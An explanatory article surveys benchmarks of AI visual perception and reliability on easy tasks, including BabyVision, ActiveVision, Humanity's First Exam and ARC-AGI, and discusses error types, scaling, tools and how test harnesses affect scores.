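The 388 questions in *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) resemble puzzles from textbooks for children under 12. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to match each item to its bin. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins. It was still the best model tested, with 49.7%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. On 20 of the questions, most leading models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.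 The comparison with children is rough, since they all came from one school and answered only those 20 questions.

Zhang and colleagues designed their test, ActiveVision, so that people have to keep looking back at the picture. Its 85 items include tracing a rope through its crossings and counting the pieces of fabric that match a template. A program draws each puzzle with random shapes, which are hard to describe in words, and an image generator turns the drawing into a photorealistic image. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% (nine items), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. On counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more of them. On tasks that required listing points along a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two.

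*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can see what is connected, what lies inside a boundary, and whether a loop of rope has a knot in it. Some tasks are questions about a picture, and others require a series of moves, such as rotating pieces of pipe until they all connect. Human scores exist only for the easier half of the test, where people answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and completed 99.9% of the multi-step tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 76.3% and 81.9%.

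Many of the 522 questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) require inferring something the picture or video doesn't show, such as why a person has stopped running after a bus. Others require judging size, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Reviewers removed questions that needed special knowledge or had disputed answers. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Without the pictures and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, so it can't have been getting most of its correct answers from the wording of the questions.

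*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) consists of 125 interactive puzzles like the ones that websites use to keep out bots. A model may have to drag a sofa around the corner of a corridor, and it receives a new screenshot after each action. Each puzzle comes in three versions. People solved 94.1% of the versions and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. Astra solved all three versions of 58.4% of the puzzles. If it had the same independent chance of solving every version, that figure would be about 41% (0.741^3), so its failures were concentrated on certain puzzles. The equivalent human figure is 84.8%, but it combines the results of three people who each played one version.

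ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 analogue clocks. In initial tests, five people got 89.1% right, while the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13.3% (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*). By April 2026, the best model score was 50.6% (Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*).

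The table gives the best model's score on each test, in per cent.

| Test | People | Best model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | 90.1 | GPT-5.4 | 50.6 |
| BabyVision | 94.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 |
| ActiveVision | 96.1 | GPT-5.5 | 10.6 |
| MindTopo, easier questions | 94.2 | GPT-6 Astra | 76.3 |
| MindTopo, easier multi-step tasks | 99.9 | GPT-6 Astra | 81.9 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 |
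| TuringSpace | 94.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 |

### Are the scores rising?

Sorting these scores by date wouldn't show a trend, because the tests differ so much in difficulty, with Astra's scores ranging from 54% to 82%. The next table instead compares successive models on the same test, which is more useful. Its MindTopo scores include the harder half of the test, so they are lower than those above.

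| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Claude Opus 4.8: 23.5 | Claude Opus 5: 30.5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 44.6 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.0 | GPT-6 Sol: 31.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 46.6 |
| MindTopo, questions | GPT-5.5: 18.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 24.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 59.5 |
| MindTopo, multi-step tasks | GPT-5.5: 8.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.8 | GPT-6 Astra: 49.8 |
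| ClockBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 13.3 | Qwen3-VL 235B: 39.4 | GPT-5.4: 50.6 |

Scores are clearly rising. The best evidence comes from Humanity's Sixth Sense, because Guo and colleagues wrote new questions and gave all the models the same ones. Some of the pictures may have been in training data, but the questions and answers were not. The ClockBench trend is less certain because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% in the first results but 18.9% on the test's own leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, so something about the test or the model must have changed. But that difference is small compared with the rise to 50.6%.

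The jump on MindTopo partly reflects which models Ge and colleagues compared. Astra did far better than GPT-6 Sol, a model of the same generation, on both Humanity's Sixth Sense and TuringSpace, so a new generation does not always bring a jump this large.

Progress also differs from task to task. On MindTopo's flat mazes, accuracy rose from 9% for GPT-5.5 to 33% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 71% for Astra. When asked which animals were inside a fence, the same three models scored 24%, 31% and 35%, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 42%. Accuracy at counting the holes in an object rose only from 27% to 33%.

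ActiveVision's very low scores come from models that their developers have since replaced. Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on mazes and knots, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score above 10.6%, but confirming this would require testing them.

Visual tests from 2024 and earlier show a similar pattern. The 2024 paper *Vision language models are blind* introduced BlindTest, whose questions Zhang and colleagues describe as ones a sighted person never misses. They consider several other early tests, including MMVP and CV-Bench, largely solved.

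It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from scale, because developers usually change the training data and methods along with model size. Chen and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL, all with long reasoning. BabyVision scores were 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. Scale helped, but slowly, with the largest model scoring less than eight points above the smallest despite having almost 60 times as many parameters.

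### What goes wrong

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause. In 53% of them, the model misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. Another 41% were wrong inferences about something out of sight, such as a hidden quantity or a person's intention. Only 5% were mistakes in reasoning from facts the model had right. On TuringSpace, Ding and colleagues found that misreadings made up a similar share, 57%, of the failures of the three best models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

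Models also fail visual tests for reasons other than misreading the image. Ge and colleagues examined failures by two older models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5. Of the failures on questions, 48% came from misreading the scene and 34% from not following the instructions, often because the model's answer was cut off before it reached a conclusion. In one multi-step puzzle, the player may swap any tile with the empty space, but both models often played as if only tiles next to the empty space could move, as in the familiar sliding puzzle. This looks like the same kind of error that models make with altered text puzzles.

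Once a model has misread a picture, further reasoning may not help. Ding and colleagues studied 293 failed attempts by three open models whose reasoning they could read in full. In 68% of the attempts, the mistaken belief behind the failure appeared within the first two steps, and the models gave up that belief in only 7.5%. In 74%, the model reported a detail that wasn't in the screenshot. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned these labels, and a person who checked 50 attempts agreed with 92% of them.

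Results from two of the studies seem to conflict on whether different models fail in the same way. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, when at least five models failed a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In ActiveVision, the six models solved mostly different items, and no item was solved by all six.

These findings are compatible, because one is about why models fail and the other is about which items they solved. Several models can be bad at judging size and still get different size questions right, through partial skill or luck. The ActiveVision result is also weak evidence that the models differ. Claude Opus 4.8 solved only two items, so all six models could have shared at most two successes. With success rates of 2% to 11%, they would rarely share even those by chance.

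The agreement between models in Humanity's Sixth Sense may come partly from the questions. A question about whether a car fits in a gap tends to lead to mistakes about size, whichever model answers it. The models also differ in which kinds of questions they get right. At the same level of reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 59% of the questions about what a person can reach, compared with 22% for Astra, although Astra scored higher overall.

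### Do models put shapes into words too early?

Chen and colleagues think the main problem is that models translate pictures into language before reasoning about them, which they call the "verbalization bottleneck". A description such as "a red car on a road" loses little that matters, but a sentence can't capture the exact outline of an irregular shape.

Chen and colleagues' evidence comes partly from training Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 similar puzzles, with rewards for correct answers. The model's BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that the training mostly improved written reasoning, which is of little use for following a line. The drop is too small to mean much, but the lack of improvement fits their explanation.

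On the leaderboard for ClockBench, a test of reading clocks, the version of Qwen3-VL 235B with long reasoning scored 14.4%, compared with 39.4% for the version without it. The two versions had different training, so the written reasoning may not have caused the lower score. GPT-5.4 later got the top score with its reasoning set to high.

Letting models draw their answers instead of putting them into words did not by itself solve the problem. Chen and colleagues asked three image generators to mark the solutions on BabyVision pictures, and none drew a single correct route through a maze or along a tangled line. Image generators may understand the questions less well than models that answer in words, so this is not a clean test of whether words are the only obstacle.

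Ge and colleagues gave models an image generator to picture the next state of a puzzle, with mixed results. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 22% to 62% on mazes and from 30% to 69% on animals inside a fence, but fell from 30% to 20% on pipes. Two other models got slightly worse on mazes. Even where accuracy rose, the image generator may have solved part of the puzzle itself.

More written reasoning sometimes helps a lot. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 30% to 74% on TuringSpace. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 improved only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at almost a hundred times the cost per item. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose shapes that are hard to describe. Having to put pictures into words may therefore cause some failures, but it doesn't explain why models misread simpler things, such as the direction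 someone is facing.

### Training, resolution and tools

Another explanation is that models have had too little practice. An experiment by Ding and colleagues helps distinguish this from a loss of detail in the vision encoder. They trained only the language model in Qwen3.5-9B, using 55,000 correct solutions to TuringSpace puzzles, and left the encoder unchanged. The share of puzzles the model solved rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, although it wrote no chain of thought. Since the encoder produced the same vectors as before, those vectors must already have contained enough detail to solve many of the puzzles the model had failed.

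Some of this gain may come from learning how the puzzles work, because the same programs generated the training and test puzzles. But the model also improved from 50.5% to 60.4% on questions about videos of real rooms, which it had not trained on. It still failed two-thirds of the TuringSpace puzzles, and the experiment can't show whether those failures came from missing detail or too little training.

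Training helps much more with some tasks than with others. Ge and colleagues trained a small model with 2 billion parameters on MindTopo's easier level. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 80% on knots and from 9% to 58% on animals inside a fence, but it never got above 14% on mazes. At least one current system can solve most mazes, since Astra solved 71% of them, but this kind of training was not enough for a small model.

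*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock shows. Advertisers often set clocks to 10:10 because it looks attractive, so models have probably seen that time far more often than any other. This would be a strong prior like the one in Memo Trap, but learned from pictures. A specialised neural network described in *It's About Time* (2021) could already read clocks in real scenes, including some at low resolution or from an angle, though it sometimes confused the two hands. Reading a clock therefore requires suitable training but not a very large model.

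Giving a model more frames from a video can also help. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of frames Astra received per video from 10 to 500, its score on the video questions rose by 17.9 points. This test didn't measure how much models would gain from sharper still images.

Models improve more when they can crop, enlarge and measure a picture with their own programs. With these tools, Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6% on ActiveVision, although it took about 14 minutes per item. Claude Opus 5 rose from 31% to 51% on part of Humanity's Sixth Sense. Both models also did far more reasoning when they had tools, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

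The errors suggest that looking more closely did help. Across four combinations of model and tools in Humanity's Sixth Sense, failures from missing an important visual clue fell from 154 without tools to 110 with them. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about depth, and failures from treating objects that overlap in the picture as if they lined up in space hardly changed, going from 102 to 101.

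Tools also fail when a model can't check what they produce. In one ActiveVision item, GPT-5.5 had to count the regions enclosed by a network of beads and strands. For a connected network without crossings, there is a simple formula:

enclosed regions = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. GPT-5.5 used the right formula, but its program confused the beads and strands with the cobblestones behind them and found only 67 strands and 56 beads, which gave 12. In a maze puzzle, a Claude model's program treated a shadowed hedge as a path. The program drew its route on the picture, and the model accepted it, though a person would have seen at a glance that the route went through the hedge.

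## Is any task easy enough that models never fail it?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked in 32 models for a range of questions so easy that the model never failed, and found almost none. Users would be safer if they knew of such a range. They soon stop asking a model to add if it can't, but a model that can add 50-digit numbers and still gets 3,913 + 92 wrong is harder to work around.

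### The search for a safe range

The models were ten of OpenAI's GPT models (up to GPT-4), ten of Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some had learned only to predict text. Developers had trained the others further, mostly to follow instructions or to give answers that people rated highly.

Zhou and colleagues tested the models in five areas and rated each question by how hard people expected it to be. They surveyed people on the difficulty of sample questions. Then they looked for a measurable feature that matched these judgements, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram, and converted it to the percentage of people expected to fail. The table gives an example from each area.

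| Area | Example | People expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24,427 and 7,120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | Rearrange "efe" to form a word | 18% |
| Places | Name the largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | 92% |
| Science | Choose what shining a light through a diamond can do | 37% |
| Changing text | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

Larger models and those with further training gave more correct answers, and models generally did worse on questions that people expected to be hard. But they still got some of the easiest ones wrong. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

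The study also separated wrong answers from avoidance, where a model refused or wrote something that wasn't an answer. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, but wrong answers replaced much of it. Suppose an early model answers 20 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one answers 50 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The later model is right far more often, but wrong answers make up 90% of its failures, compared with 25% for the early model. In a second survey, people often accepted wrong answers as correct. They rarely did so on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

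This is why the title calls the newer models "less reliable" even though they were right more often. Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if people can predict where it will fail. A model that gets 80% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right is poor but predictable. A successor that gets 80% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right is better, but its failures are harder to predict.

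### How far the finding reaches

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a group on AI and data at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that the paper was "very interesting and well-worked". But the paper provides weaker evidence about easy tasks than about predictability.

Many of the questions aren't easy in the sense used here. All three published examples about places have an expected failure rate above 90%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are high in some areas because most of the people they surveyed weren't experts. The ratings also record people's expectations rather than measured performance. The expected failure rate for 24,427 + 7,120 is 35%, but few adults with pen and paper would get it wrong that often. The best evidence about easy tasks therefore comes from short anagrams and small sums, and easy additions came close to being a range where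 models never fail.

Comparing gains in percentage points also makes progress on hard questions look larger. If a new model's error rate falls from 80% to 50% on hard questions and from 10% to 5% on easy ones, the gain on hard questions looks six times as large. But errors fell by half on the easy questions and by only 37.5% on the hard ones.

Each score was an average over 15 wordings of the question. This is a fair test because users word their prompts differently. But a model that answers correctly with 14 of the wordings and always fails with the fifteenth scores 93%, and a user who knew to avoid that wording would still have a range of tasks on which the model never fails. Zhou and colleagues checked for this and found that models with further training were less sensitive to wording, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

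Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, says that Ilya Sutskever predicted in 2022 that the mismatch between what people and models find hard might shrink over time. It says the study shows this has not happened. But the newest models in the study date from 2023, and one year is a short test of that prediction. The study also left out models with reasoning training.

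To address that gap, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published a set of examples from four later models, two of them with reasoning training. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" for "myyum". The correct answer is "yummy", since "mummy" needs three m's and "myyum" has only two. Llama 3.1 405B also failed on "yummy" after solving a much harder anagram. On some of the hardest questions, o1-mini and o1-preview worked for 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of responding that they couldn't solve them.

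Zhou and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. There are two pairs for each model, each made up of a hard question it solved and an easy one it missed. These examples show that such failures still happened, but not how often. A model that fails one easy anagram in a thousand could produce the same examples as one that fails one in five.

### Real errors and faulty questions

Mistakes in old tests also make it hard to find a safe range. Once the best models score about 95% on a test, researchers tend to blame the other 5% on faulty questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether faulty questions explained the remaining errors.

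Researchers took questions from 15 older tests of arithmetic, logic, reading, common sense and understanding pictures and tables. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected official answers that were wrong, such as an answer of 2 to a problem that describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies and asks how many bags there are. They removed faulty questions, such as one in which a farmer has ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.

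Faulty questions caused most of the errors on many of the tests, including 77% of those on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. They caused 48% of the errors on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues later turned into variants, and only 10% on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

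The table shows how many errors remained for eight of the models after the cleaning. The last column is an average over all the tests except the one with pictures.

| Model | Simplest arithmetic (421 questions) | GSM8K (274) | Winograd (195) | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high reasoning effort | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1.64% |
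| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1.91% |
| GPT-4o, August version | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2.40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 7 | 17 | 4.02% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 6 | 27 | 6.88% |
| Mistral Small | 1 | 19 | 39 | 11.09% |

Some tasks look easy enough, but the test was too small to show that models never fail them. Of the 24 model versions that Vendrow and colleagues tested, 11 made no errors on the 421 questions in the first column, which combines three sets of very simple word problems. A model with a true error rate of 0.7% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 421 right, since 0.993^421 is about 0.05. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 questions without an error.

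The larger models in the table also did better on easy questions. Llama 3.1 405B made fewer than half as many errors on average as the 70B version, and GPT-4o had about a third of GPT-4o mini's error rate. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 gained little on easy questions. One likely reason is that all the models Vendrow and colleagues tested could reason step by step before answering, whereas some of Zhou and colleagues' prompts told the model to give no explanation. Vendrow and colleagues also tested later models and cleaned the questions, so wrong official answers and bad wording didn't hide part of the improvement.

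Reasoning training didn't help equally on every task. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the most reliable on mathematics, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, did best on Winograd. o1-mini made 19 errors on it, nearly twice as many as GPT-4o.

Some faulty questions probably remain in the cleaned tests, because nobody inspected a question when every model agreed with its wrong official answer. The researchers may also have removed a few questions that most people would answer easily, since judging ambiguity is partly subjective. People make arithmetic mistakes too, but there are no human scores on the cleaned tests to compare with the models' scores.

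Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this even after stating the order correctly. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. In one problem, it calculated that a school needs 4,422 / 6 = 737 buses, then wrote that it had to round up and answered 738. It made this mistake about 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

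### Systematic and random errors

The two patterns call for different remedies. A user can learn that a model always confuses first and second, but can't tell in advance which one of five bus problems will go wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these two kinds of error with a standard tool from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, such as a tendency to choose one particular wrong answer. Variance is the random part, the tendency to give different answers to the same question on different tries. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance.

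A simple version of the calculation scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model gets a question right with probability p, its average score is p, which falls short of the perfect score by 1 − p. Then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the random and non-random parts of its error add up to its error rate, 1 − p, and the random part is a fraction p of that total. If the models that confuse first and second are right at most 15% of the time on every such question, no more than 15% of their error is random. If Claude has the same 20% chance of wrongly rounding up on every bus problem, it is right 80% of the time, so 80% of its error is random.

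The same split distinguishes the imaginary models A and B, which were both wrong 10% of the time. Model A could miss any question, so 90% of its error is random, while none of model B's error is random because it always missed the same question. Asking each question three times and taking the most common answer would raise model A's accuracy to 97.2% but leave model B's at 90%.

*The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, an essay about the paper, lists Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 among the models tested. According to the essay, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on hard ones. Longer reasoning made errors more random on every type of task but barely changed accuracy.

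A model can become more consistent without failing less often. If a developer turned model A into model B, the random share of the error would fall from 90% to zero, but the error rate would stay at 10%. The essay reports that larger models became more reliable on simple questions, so the errors that remain on easy tasks should increasingly be ones that a model makes every time, and trying again would help less and less.

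A rising random share can mislead in the opposite way, because the share can rise while random error falls. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, the random share rises from 20% to 50% even though random error has halved. The researchers also trained small neural networks to imitate a simple procedure, moving step by step to the lowest point of a curve, and found that random error came to make up most of the total as the networks grew. The essay takes this to mean that larger networks applied the rule less consistently, but a larger random share isn't enough to show that.

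The choice of questions also makes the result weaker evidence about easy tasks. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU. An easy question in these tests may be easy only for a model, or only compared with the other questions.

### A test of consistency

Humanity's First Exam, the Google test with the coffee mugs, suits this question better because it repeats questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social-media posts about embarrassing failures. They used these and other sources to build a trial set of 500 prompts, from which they identified 23 basic skills, such as simple arithmetic, following a formatting rule, or knowing that objects don't vanish when out of sight. They then wrote new questions, each meant to test a single skill, and 321 passed the filters. The final test has 136 question families covering 20 skills.

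Each family contains one of these original questions, called the seed, and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One seed shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The models had no web search and couldn't run programs, so they couldn't enlarge the picture as some models did in the tests of visual skills.

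A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most families of the 18 models, 92.4%, although it answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The fifth-best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

This scoring makes small differences look large. The testers ran each prompt six times, and the usual estimate of pass^4 from six tries is the share of the 15 possible sets of four that contain no wrong answer. If one of the six answers is wrong, only 5 of the 15 sets avoid it, so the estimate for that prompt is 33%. If Kelly and colleagues used this method, a model with a single wrong answer among the 24 for a family would lose two-thirds of the credit. That is appropriate if someone plans to run a task unattended thousands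 of times, but it is a harsh summary of a model that was right 23 times out of 24.

The scores also understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because each seed had to make at least one model in the selection panel fail.

### Failures that cluster

If a model answers each prompt correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 16 answers right is

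0.97^16 ≈ 0.61

The five best models score 96% to 98% on a single try and pass 85.8% of the families on average. If errors were spread evenly over the test, a model with similar accuracy should pass only about 61%. The errors must therefore cluster on particular prompts or families, leaving the rest almost error-free.

Astra's two scores show how strong the clustering is. It gets 2.2% of its answers wrong, which is 0.022 × 16 = 0.35 wrong answers per set of 16. All of these fall in the 7.6% of sets that it doesn't pass. The average number of wrong answers in a failed set is therefore

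0.35 / 0.076 ≈ 4.6

If Astra's errors were independent, it would fail about 30% of the families, with only about 1.2 wrong answers in each failed family. The actual average is 4.6, so Astra usually doesn't fail a family because of one slip. It would average about 4.6 if it missed one of the four prompts on every try and occasionally missed another, or if it had a 29% chance of error on each of the four. The two scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

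Most of the test is therefore close to the safe range Zhou and colleagues were looking for, at least for Astra, but a small part is clearly outside it.

Kelly and colleagues also ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The five best models had a family pass@4 of 100%, meaning that they could solve every family when they needed only one success in four tries, which supports the second explanation. But this standard is easier to meet by guessing when questions have few plausible answers. A model that can't count the mugs in a picture but can narrow the number down to four possibilities has a 68% chance of guessing correctly at least once in four tries (1 − 0.75^4). Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore be lucky guessing by models that have only part of the ability.

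### Which prompts still fail, and for whom

Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. In Faisal's finer breakdown, 31% come from misjudging positions, directions or paths in a picture and 23% from miscounting objects. The visual tests of 2025 and 2026 showed the same weaknesses. The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, so it also depends on how many prompts contain pictures.

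Kelly and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and found that more test-time compute helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. This fits the failed attempts on TuringSpace, in which models rarely corrected their early mistaken assumptions. It also helps explain why the remaining errors are mostly visual, since reasoning has already removed many of the other errors.

Comparisons between individual skills are less reliable because the test has only two families on cause and effect, three on basic arithmetic and four on common sense and physics. A model that fails one of the two cause-and-effect families loses half its score for that skill.

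The human results are surprising at first. Four people answered each seed, and according to Faisal a seed entered the final set only if at least three of them were right. On a single try, they averaged 90.8%, which is seven points below Astra. If that average covers exactly the final seeds, then all four people were right on about 63% of them and one person was wrong on the other 37%, because

0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 75% ≈ 90.8%

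The best models are therefore more accurate than an average person on a test that Google designed to make them fail. Dropping seeds that two or more people missed raised the human score, and keeping only seeds that a panel model had missed lowered the models' scores. The models also answered all the variants, while this human figure covers only the seeds. Even so, it would be wrong to say that people find these questions easy and the best models of late 2026 don't, at least on a single try.

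As with the car-wash poll, single answers can't show how consistent each person is, so there is no human figure to compare with Astra's 92.4%. The human figure could be anywhere from about 21%, if a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each of 16 answers, to almost 90.8%, if people would misread the same few questions every time. People lose concentration over 16 similar questions, but they can also check their work when they know every answer has to be right.

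## Do failures move to new tasks, or do testers find new ones?

When models begin to pass a test, testers usually write a new one, and the models fail again. The failures may have moved to new tasks, or they may have become rarer and the testers went looking for the ones that were left. The ARC-AGI tests are a good case to study because there have been three versions, each designed to be feasible for people and hard for the models of its time.

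### Three versions of one test

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The task is to work out the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Models made little progress until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported these results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In the same post, it announced a second version that would be easy for people but harder for AI.

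The second version, from March 2025, has the same kind of puzzle. The o3 model that OpenAI released that spring scored 41% to 53% on the first version, depending on how long it reasoned, but no more than 3% on the second, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI reported 95.0% for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*. The highest score since then in ARC Prize's *Results* is 95.8%, for GPT-6.2 in November.

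The third version, from March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The table shows how quickly scores then rose under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto predicted there in July that models would solve the third version by the end of the year if the trend continued.

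| Model | Reported | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 |

These scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the number of actions the model took and squares the result, up to a cap:

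level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model can therefore score near zero by finishing levels very slowly, but the early models mostly didn't finish them.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference in scores comes from the harness, the program that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can see.

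OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise the older parts of the record instead of losing them. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

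Astra's 99.9% comes from a second harness that makes the same two changes. Astra scored 96.7% there even with its reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. It therefore seems to have lost most of its points in the standard harness because it lost track of what it had learned, not because it couldn't work out the games.

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models over time, because the earlier models also used the standard harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from two different tests. The 99.9% figure is more informative about whether Astra can solve such games at all, because people who play them can remember their earlier thinking, and the games don't require players to forget it.

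A harness can also inflate a model's score if its makers build in knowledge of the games. The Decoder's launch report mentions a hand-made harness that scored 97.1% on a game it was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not software made for the benchmark. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with 30.2% officially. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it fits the other evidence that the official score understated what the model could do.

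By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. ARC Prize has published results from both kinds of harness since September, so these figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

### Are these tasks easy?

ARC Prize calls the games easy, and even fun, for people. Its own data support this only for some of them.

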